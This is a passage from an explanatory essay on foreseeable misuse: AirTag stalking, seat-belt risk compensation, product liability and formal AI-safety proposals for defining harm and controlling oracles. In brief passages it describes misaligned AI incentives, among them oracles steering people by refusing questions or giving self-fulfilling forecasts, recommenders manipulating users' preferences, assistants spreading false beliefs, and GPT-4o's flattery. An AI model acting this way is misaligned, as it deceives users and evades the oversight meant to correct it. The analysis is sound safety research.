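Apple foresaw some of this misuse. If someone else's AirTag travels with an iPhone, the phone alerts its owner, and the tag eventually plays a sound. Android users at first had no warning. In December 2021 Apple gave them an app, but they had to suspect that someone was tracking them, download it and run each scan by hand, according to Daily Hornet's *AirTag Lawsuit Filed by Woman Who Were Stalked by Ex-Partners*. *AirGuard* (2022) presents an app built to fill this gap. *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025) reports that Apple and Google introduced a joint specification for alerts across both kinds of phone in May 2024, and that Samsung, Tile and several smaller brands also support it.

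According to *Track You!* (2023), an iPhone typically alerts victims that they are being tracked only after several hours, or when they reach home or another place they often visit, and it gives no alert if Bluetooth is off. By the time an alert arrives, the stalker may already have most of the day's route and may know the victim's home address.

A phone can measure how long a stranger's tag has been nearby but not why it is there, so it delays the alert to limit false alarms. Suppose that on a given day one phone in 100,000 is travelling with a stalker's tag, while one in 100 spends ten minutes near a stranger's tag on a bus or train. Alerts after ten minutes would produce 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and people would soon ignore them. If waiting several hours cut the innocent cases to one in 10,000, there would be ten false alarms for every real one, but a stalker could track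 the victim for those hours before the alert.

In *AirCatch*, Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026) judge that existing defences are still uneven, often fail across brands and can be slow in crowded places. They built a receiver for about $10 that recognises a tracker by tiny imperfections in its radio hardware. It raised no false alarms in their tests, which included commutes and an airport. A detector like this could help people who already suspect someone is following them, but others have little reason to carry one.

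One of the two Michigan women says her iPhone never alerted her to the tag in her car, which her 12-year-old son found. The other, who had an Android phone in 2023, says she learned of the tag under her back seat only when her niece's iPhone detected it.

### Seat belts and riskier driving

A device can also lead people into danger when nobody means any harm. A driver who feels safer may drive faster because they expect a crash to hurt them less. Economists call this risk compensation, or offsetting behaviour.

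Suppose a safety device cuts the chance of dying in a crash by a fraction *e*, and drivers respond by having a fraction *x* more crashes of the same severity. Deaths among the people it protects are multiplied by

(1 − *e*)(1 + *x*),

so they fall as long as *x* < *e*/(1 − *e*). Crash tests have put *e* for seat belts at 45 per cent, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Drivers would then need to crash 82 per cent more often to cancel the benefit to themselves.

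Seat belts don't protect pedestrians. Suppose that 1,000 people in cars and 200 pedestrians die each year where nobody wears a belt. Then everyone starts wearing one, and crashes of all kinds rise by 20 per cent. Deaths in cars fall to 660 and pedestrian deaths rise to 240, so the belts save 300 lives a year overall. A correct proof that the belt holds at a given force would not cover the 40 extra pedestrian deaths.

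In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had completely cancelled the benefit of the 1966 safety rules, which required belts and other devices in all new cars. He compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that the rules had not affected the highway death rate. In his account, drivers had more accidents but less harmful ones, and extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside.

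Most later tests found that the devices saved lives overall. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some, but the engineering benefit appeared to far outweigh it.

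Laws that require people to wear seat belts provide a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that deaths in cars fell by 5 to 9 per cent where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists showed no clear change, although they rose in some versions, mostly for states that had tightened a weaker law and when the analysis gave larger states more weight.

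The main dissent is *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), which followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on accidents or injuries, so the paper inferred that drivers had offset the extra safety by driving faster. But it had no data on how fast anyone drove, and only 16 accidents in the sample caused evident injury or worse. Early airbags were supposed to prevent about one injury in five, or roughly three of those 16, and the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

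Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and would ask a student who handed it in to redo it, as he told Chicago Booth Review in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still thinks that every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says his critics dispute only its size. That seems right. The response to seat belts was probably small, but nobody could have worked out its size by examining the belt, and a new device might provoke a much larger one.

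### Cutting in front of self-driving cars

Other people also adapt to a device. Dalrymple and colleagues warned that drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars, citing a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* The 998 drivers surveyed in China and South Korea said they were more willing to bully a self-driving car than a human driver. People don't always do what they say they will, so this was weak evidence of how drivers behave on real roads.

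*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of other human drivers.

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

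Drivers cutting in typically left less room in front of Waymo cars, even when comparing only cars at similar speeds, but the tightest gaps were rarer in front of Waymo cars. Some drivers may be exploiting a car that always gives way, while others may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. Waymo cars also keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which could itself change how people cut in.

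Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, warn of inaccuracies in the Waymo data and decline to draw conclusions about traffic from it. The field experiments they review are small, and their results differ. In a test with 18 drivers, people accepted smaller gaps around automated cars, while in one with nine drivers, traffic was steadier and the risk of crashes was lower.

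If the difference is real, a proof that a car keeps a safe distance could rest on an assumption that was true only before the car arrived. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra two metres of buffer, but drivers might adapt to that as well, since a longer gap is easier to cut into.

### Design, guard, warn

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, already requires designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the designer did not intend but that could result from readily predictable human behaviour. Such behaviour typically includes lapses of concentration, shortcuts, reflexes when something goes wrong, and the behaviour of children. The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, due to apply from January 2027, has almost the same definition.

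The designer lists the likely misuses, estimates how probable and how severe the harm from each is, and then reduces the risk in a fixed order. For instance, people will predictably reach into a paper shredder to clear a jam. The best remedy is to remove the danger by making the slot too narrow for fingers. If some danger remains, the designer adds a guard, such as a switch that stops the blades when someone lifts the cover. A warning label comes last because it works only if people read and obey it.

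An AirTag falls outside the regulation because it has no moving machinery, but the same method applies. Apple cannot design the danger out, because a tag that can find a handbag can also find the person carrying it. The alerts serve as guards. In 2022 Apple announced a warning, shown to people setting up a tag, that tracking someone without consent is a crime in many places. The warning may deter a worried parent or a jealous partner who had not thought about the law, but it will do little to stop a determined stalker.

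People can also misuse a device by defeating its safeguards. In October 2026, ElevationLab withdrew its AirTag Silencer accessory after critics pointed out that it could help stalkers (Mendes, 2026, *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*). Two weeks later, AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) described a lawsuit over alerts that someone had disabled with an iPhone's passcode. Partners often know each other's passcodes, so a designer who pictures the stalker as a stranger could easily miss this risk.

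With enough reports of misuse, engineers can estimate how incomplete their list of misuses is. They divide the number of kinds of misuse reported exactly once by the total number of reports, using a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a maker has 1,000 reports, and 30 kinds of misuse appear in only one report each, about 3 per cent of future reports should describe a new kind. The estimate assumes that people go on misusing the product in much the same ways. If nobody has used the product yet, both numbers are zero and the formula gives no estimate.

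People may also combine a new device with things they already own. If 10,000 other products are on sale, there are 10,000 ways to pair the device with one of them and about 50 million ways to combine it with two. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all by hand.

### Product liability

Courts apply a similar idea after harm happens. Stalking victims sued Apple in California in 2022, arguing that the AirTag's design was defective. They said it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way" (quoted in PhoneArena, *Judge says Apple must face a lawsuit over the use of AirTag*).

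They also accused Apple of negligence. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose that better alerts would add $1 to the cost of each tag and would prevent a $20,000 harm for one tag in 5,000. The expected saving is $4 a tag, so leaving them out would be negligent. The calculation depends on how often people misuse the product, which is the number that a maker of something new does not have.

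In 2024 the judge, Vince Chhabria, tentatively concluded that the Californian victims had "adequately alleged" negligence (The Record, *In AirTags stalking lawsuit, federal judge says Apple likely negligent*). He then refused to dismiss the negligence and product liability claims (Law&Crime, *'Discovery may move forward immediately'*). That November he dismissed product liability claims from people outside California (Law360, case summary in *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*).

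In March 2026 the judge declined to let the victims sue together as three nationwide classes (Mealey's, *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple*, 2026). At a hearing he had compared the case to the many suits against Uber over sexual assaults by drivers (Atkins, *Apple AirTag Plaintiffs Can't Get Class Cert. In Tracking Suit*, 2026). By May Apple faced more than 30 separate lawsuits (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied*, 2026). None of these rulings decided whether Apple is liable.

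### When someone else chooses to do the harm

A maker can reply that the stalker is responsible for the stalking. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of this view in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette into bracken. As the flames are dying, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. They argue that, in general, a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who exploits a situation breaks the chain of causation back to the person who created it. Scanlon reasons similarly about speech in his argument about the listener's judgement.

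The principle carries weight in criminal law. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had handed another man a syringe of heroin, because the user had freely injected himself and so the supplier had not caused his death. The principle also fits common sense about ordinary products such as kitchen knives, which would be too risky to sell if every deliberate misuse counted against the maker.

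Hart and Honoré held that a person's free, informed and deliberate act can break the causal link between someone else's earlier act and a harm, but they did not apply this principle to everyone who acts in between. A child, a person under threat or someone mistaken about the facts does not act in a fully free and informed way. The principle also does not fit a driver who speeds because they are wearing a seat belt, since that driver is careless and does not intend to hurt anyone.

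Courts also make exceptions when a duty exists to guard against other people's wrongdoing. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator still had to pay because his duty to lock the door existed to keep thieves out. American courts often hold, similarly, that if conduct is negligent because it makes someone else's crime likely, that crime does not excuse it.

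California's Supreme Court went further in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court held the station liable because the station could have foreseen that young listeners would drive recklessly to win.

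Manufacturers are not always liable for harms they could foresee. A 2005 federal law shields American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that people commit with their products, even though such crimes are predictable.

The foreseeability test is also weakest for new inventions. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, including software, and takes foreseeable use into account. But in most cases it lets a maker avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The first people hurt by a new kind of device may therefore have a claim only against whoever misused it, if they can find that person.

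## Ways to write people into the safety requirement

A safety requirement would have to rule out harm in advance, whereas liability law decides who pays after a new device has hurt someone. No list of human behaviours is complete, so researchers have looked for other ways to include people in the requirement. Four outputs are a good test of these approaches, one for each way that harm can pass through people: a letter that falsely accuses a neighbour of poisoning the reader's dog, a fast factoring program, a cheap synthetic dye and a coin-sized tracker.

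### Infiltration across a person's boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a living thing as something with an inside and a boundary, such as a cell with its membrane. This divides the world into four parts. For a person, the viscera *V* are everything inside, including the brain. The active boundary *A* is the part that the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement. The passive boundary *P* is the part that the surroundings mainly control, such as the light falling on the retina. The environment *E* is everything else.

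Critch defines infiltration as

Infil = Aggₜ *I*((*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁); *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ).

The vertical bar means "given", and Agg combines the values for every moment *t*, for example by averaging them. Someone who knows a person's inner state, actions and perceptions at one moment can try to predict the person's inner state and actions at the next. Infiltration is the number of bits by which also knowing the environment would improve that prediction.

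Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine fires a strong X-ray beam at a sleeping person. The sleeper perceives nothing either way, but the beam damages cells inside the body, so infiltration is one bit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the demolition crew's slip of paper reads "GO" or "NO", and the crew chief always obeys it. Infiltration is zero even though the coin toss determines what the chief does, because the formula takes *P* as given and *P* already includes the light from the slip. Once we know what the chief saw, knowing how the coin fell adds no information.

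The same holds for everything that reaches people through their senses. The accusing letter has zero infiltration, and an honest letter would too. The factoring program that an attacker reads and the news to growers that their orders have stopped also have zero infiltration. So does the tracker, which reports where a car is without changing anything inside its driver. If the formula didn't take perception as given, the letter would count as infiltration, but so would a recipe or a shouted warning.

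Critch allows for boundary crossings that respect the other side. In one example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other because each opens up according to its own way of making decisions. This standard doesn't rule out the letter, since a reader who believes it and attacks the neighbour is also acting on their own decision.

A limit on infiltration could still rule out the letter if the proof also covered the reader's attack on the neighbour, because that attack crosses the neighbour's boundary. The world model would then have to predict whether the reader will attack.

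### Features that might be enough for survival

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, wants to use boundaries for a narrower purpose. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people can find a set of understandable features of possible futures, each of which is zero when nothing violates it and negative otherwise. Humanity very probably survives if every feature stays near zero, and existing science could supply the technology to keep them there. The idea resembles a noise limit, since people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels without knowing what makes music good.

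None of the four outputs refutes the hypothesis, because stalking or a farmer's ruin does not threaten humanity's survival. Gradual disempowerment is a harder test, because it could happen through voluntary sales, without anyone having to cross a bodily boundary until very late. Features based only on boundaries would stay near zero throughout. Dalrymple accepts that protecting boundaries is not enough for safety, and agrees in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that a specification would probably need separate requirements for things such as clean air and water.

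The same interview raises the problem of consent. A patient may want a surgeon to remove a tumour, but a system that protected every boundary, including the skin, would prevent the operation. Dalrymple hoped that "boundary protocols", rules by which people can agree to have a boundary crossed, would solve this, but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

Such rules would bring persuasion back into the requirement. Suppose a healthy patient agrees to an operation after receiving a false tumour diagnosis by letter. The letter has zero infiltration, and the patient's agreement permits the operation. To exclude this case, the rules would have to cover what the patient believed and who made them believe it, which would require a definition of manipulation.

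### Comparing harm with what would have happened

The method of keeping many theories and acting on the most pessimistic one works with any definition of harm that gives a yes-or-no answer, and Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of definition to others. Two groups published formal candidate definitions in 2022. Both define harm counterfactually, by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

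Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let *y* be the actual outcome, *z* the outcome that the default would have produced, and *U* how good an outcome is for the person. The harm is

*h* = E[max(0, *U*(*z*) − *U*(*y*))],

where E is the average over the possible values of *z*, given everything known about the actual case. The maximum keeps benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others.

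Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility *d* in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for that person than *d*;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

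They also use a broader notion of cause. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, so comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Under that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

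Both groups apply their definitions to a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the results.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cures | 60% | 80% |
| Effect on the rest | None, so half of them die | Kills them |
| Total who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 16% | 20% |

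Richens and colleagues count patients as harmed if they died after treatment and would have lived without it. By this count, treatment 1 harms no one, because it never kills, and treatment 2 harms half of the patients it kills, because the other half would have died of the disease untreated. Beckers and colleagues also compare each treatment with the other. They count 16 per cent of patients as harmed by treatment 1, because 20 per cent die after it and treatment 2 would have cured four in five of them. They count everyone whom treatment 2 kills as harmed, including patients who would have died of the disease untreated.

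These differences matter for the factoring program. Suppose one oracle releases it on Monday, but another would have released it on Tuesday if the first had not. Compared with staying silent, Monday's release adds only a day's worth of harm, but under the broader notion of cause, it caused the thefts.

If the stalker would otherwise have bought a tracker that sends no alerts, the AirTag harms the victim but does not strictly harm them, because they would have fared even worse without it. Beckers and colleagues reach the same result for a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, when doing nothing would have led to a worse crash.

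Whether the dye harms growers depends on the default. By Richens and colleagues' definition, it does if the default is to keep the dye off the market. Beckers and colleagues let the default utility vary with what people are entitled to expect. A waiter who gets no tip suffers harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. On Mill's view that competitors have no right to protection from disappointment, growers suffer no harm, like the second waiter. Applying the formula therefore requires first deciding what growers are entitled to expect.

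The letter shows how much causal knowledge these definitions require. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 100 in a million people who read the letter attack a neighbour, and that the rate is the same among people who do not read it. The letter might affect nobody, or it might calm all 100 people who would have attacked and provoke 100 others. By Richens and colleagues' definition, the share of readers whom the letter turns violent could be anything from zero to 100 in a million. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same reader both with and without the letter. Narrowing it requires a causal model of how individual readers respond.

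Such models exist for some drugs. Richens and colleagues used one built from trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, and found that a slightly lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the expected benefit by only 2 per cent. Even this model depends on an assumption about how one patient's responses to different doses are related. The researchers disagree about how widely the broader definition can be applied. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to involve only a few variables, while Richens and colleagues consider their definition unworkable for anything but simple models, which would exclude a case like a letter with a million readers.

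### Measuring how many goals people can reach

More recent work tries to protect people's power to get what they want, whatever that is. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of this power that takes into account what people know about the AI's actions and expect from one another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a version for whole populations from a list of desirable properties.

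They treat a goal as any condition of the world that a person might want. Let *C* be the probability that the person reaches a given goal, reduced if reaching it takes a long time. The person's power in bits is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The square, which is Heitzig and Potham's suggested exponent, gives more weight to goals that people can reach reliably. Someone who can choose between eight certain outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. For a population, the measure is

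*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

where the sum runs over people and *ξ* sets how much extra weight the least powerful receive.

As a test, suppose a million buyers and a thousand growers can each reach eight goals. The cheap dye gives every buyer the equivalent of 8.08 goals and leaves every grower with two. Total power rises if the sum inside the formula falls.

| *ξ* | Growers add to the sum | Buyers subtract from it | Total power |
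|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,238 | Rises |
| 2 | 234 | 308 | Rises |
| 3 | 123 | 57 | Falls |

An AI that maximised this measure would release the dye if its designers set *ξ* to 2 and withhold it if they set *ξ* to 3. At least the choice is explicit, and people can argue about it before the AI acts. Heitzig and Potham favour strong protection for the least powerful. At *ξ* = 3, if one person loses their only bit of power, no gain to seven others with one bit each can make up for the loss.

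For the factoring program and the tracker, the measure depends on a model of how people with a given goal behave. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI guided by the measure to hand over the means of harm only if it predicts that people will very probably not use them to do harm. But the basic model averages over every goal other people might have, so it does not account for the fact that most people who buy trackers want to find their keys. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding estimates of people's actual goals, which would bring back some of the uncertainty they wanted to avoid.

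The measure could even favour some manipulative letters. Farmers who share a well might each save water only if they believed the others were saving it too. A false letter to that effect might then leave all of them able to reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might spread false beliefs in situations like this. They suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

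So far their results concern small theoretical examples. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested a related idea in a simulated grid, where an assistant moved boxes to increase one user's options while a bystander shared the space. The assistant disempowered the bystander at a rate of 56 per cent when it could push and pull only the boxes next to it, and 31 per cent when it could move any box. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal did no better, and its rates in the same two conditions were 61 and 58 per cent. A measure of power therefore has to include everyone an output affects, which is difficult when a designer cannot know who they will be, as with the maker of a tracker that could end up in anyone's car.

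### Leaving the AI one permitted answer

Another approach is to word the request so that only one answer is correct, which restricts the AI rather than describing people. The 2022 proposal for an oracle that answers through interactive proofs does this with certificates. A certificate is data that lets a verifier quickly confirm a solution, as the two factors of a number do. The oracle must give the shortest certificate, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short.

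The AI never has to hand over the certificate, because people can reconstruct it from proved yes-or-no answers. To get a program of up to 1,024 bits, they first use ten questions to find the length of the shortest qualifying program, asking whether any has at most 512 bits and then halving the remaining range each time. They then ask whether any qualifying program of that length starts with 0. If the answer is no, the program must start with 1. They continue one bit at a time, so they need at most 1,034 questions to get the whole program. Interactive proofs are useful here because the AI must also prove its "no" answers, which can be much harder than giving an example.

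The AI's one remaining choice is whether to refuse or delay an answer. It could steer people towards some questions by refusing others. The proposal suggests fixing the list of questions and the waiting time in advance, though this would reduce flexibility.

The factoring program still breaks RSA when it is the only permitted answer, and the rule can make other answers worse. The shortest design for a device that finds lost suitcases would leave out the alerts that warn strangers about a hidden tracker. If someone asks for the page that will sell the most soup, the only correct answer may be the most manipulative page possible.

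### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Forecasts need a different remedy, because an oracle rewarded for accuracy might choose a self-fulfilling forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke remove this incentive with a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

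*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the real result, *o* is the forecast, and *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)². The best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms the reasoning with a diagram of causes, in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

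Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. In their simulation, a company that would earn 10 without a forecast earns 13 if the oracle publishes a forecast of 10. Only a forecast of 17.5 would still be correct after publication.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual forecast describes a world in which no one reads it, which its reader knows is not the actual world. But several different forecasts may each remain correct after publication. For example, a founder might succeed with probability 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1, and with probability 0.9 if it announces 0.9. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a fixed rule.

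The rule starts with the set of outcomes that could happen if the oracle said nothing. It then adds what would happen if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. For the company, a version that reports intervals would give the range from 10 to 17.5. Heitzig deliberately leaves the oracle's influence in place, arguing that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do.

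The counterfactual oracle works only for questions whose results an automatic system can check. To learn whether a treatment works, people must test it in the cases where the answer stays hidden. Training is also slow. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, 500 scored answers require about 50,000 questions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent such motives from arising. They propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, so that the consequences of its predictions never affect its training. They argue that this training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that secretly steers events. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*).

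Measuring the increase in risk in log-odds can make the guardrail withhold the less harmful of two answers and release the more harmful one. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, because the log-odds rise by 6.9. It would release an answer that raises a risk from 10 to 11 per cent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.11. Across a million separate cases, the first answer would cause about one extra harm and the second about 10,000.

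Bengio and colleagues' argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but excludes deliberate misuse by people. Someone could write a thousand versions of the accusing letter, ask the predictor how likely each one is to convince the reader, and use its truthful answers to choose which one to send.

### Scoring an AI as if people had not changed

An AI that acts over time, such as a system that recommends articles, may get more reward if it makes its users more predictable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive to do this by changing how designers calculate the reward. The designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The paper's main example is people's preferences. The designers then score each action as if the delicate part had developed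 as it would have under a default action.

In a small example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and calculate the score as if the person were still standing there, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

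Farquhar and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the motive makes a system safe only if its accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. They call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

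The dye example shows why stability matters. If the designers mark growers' livelihoods as delicate, the AI has no reason either to ruin growers or to spare them, because its score leaves out what happens to them. If they mark readers' beliefs as delicate, the AI would have no motive to write the accusing letter, but it would also have no motive to write an honest advertisement or a health warning, which work by changing beliefs too. The objective does nothing about a factoring program or a tracker that a person has asked for.

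### Controls on questions, recipients and release

People can also limit the harm with measures outside the proof, such as not asking dangerous questions. This works when the danger is obvious, as in a request for a factoring program, though it gives up any good use the answer might have had. It works less well when the danger is hidden, as in the school's request for a timetabling program. Armstrong and O'Rourke also advise against asking an oracle whose answers are published any question where naming an unlikely result would make it likely, which excludes many questions about markets and elections.

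Limiting who receives an answer can give defenders time, as with the Bitcoin bug, but the rumours about Anthropic's quantum algorithm show how quickly a secret can leak. The accusing letter can do harm even if only one person receives it. Limits also give power to the people who do receive the answer. With a working factoring program, for example, they could forge other people's signatures.

Staged release means starting with a few users and expanding if nothing goes wrong. It suits the tracker fairly well. If one buyer in 10,000 will use the tracker for stalking, a first stage with 30,000 buyers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one stalker. The makers would still have to hear about the case, and the victim would already have suffered. Staged release does not suit the factoring program, because the first user can copy the program to everyone else.

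Releasing the dye slowly protects growers by giving them time to find other work. Suppose the law lets the factory sell 100,000 units in the first year and 100,000 more each year after that, in a market of a million units a year where the dye saves buyers 4 a unit and growers earn a surplus of 2 a unit. Over ten years, growers keep 9 million that an immediate release would have taken from them, and buyers forgo 18 million in savings. Releasing the dye at once and paying the growers 9 million would leave buyers better off and growers no worse off, provided that someone made the buyers pay.

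Human reviewers could read each output before its release. They would probably recognise a factoring program, though each reviewer would then know how to break RSA. The accusing letter could mislead a reviewer just as it could any other reader. Since the listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials were poor at spotting false claims, reviewers would need a way to check facts independently.

AI that helps reviewers can also mislead those who would have been right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give experts a short list of possible answers. It counts harm only in cases where the expert would have been right without the system, and looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. This requires a causal model of how the expert decides, and under the paper's assumptions the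 data may give only a range for the harm. The method is more practical for experts who choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, with many past cases on record, than for reviewers of new inventions.

Monitoring after release is the last chance to notice a mistake, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and it can also reveal less obvious problems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) graded real conversations on Claude.ai by their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements and actions. For beliefs, the moderate level includes conversations where the AI endorses a doubtful belief or fails to challenge a mistaken one. Such grades could show a company that a new model has become more flattering before anyone sues. But someone has to read or automatically classify private conversations to produce them, and the record doesn't show what happens after a user copies out a letter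 and posts it to a neighbour.
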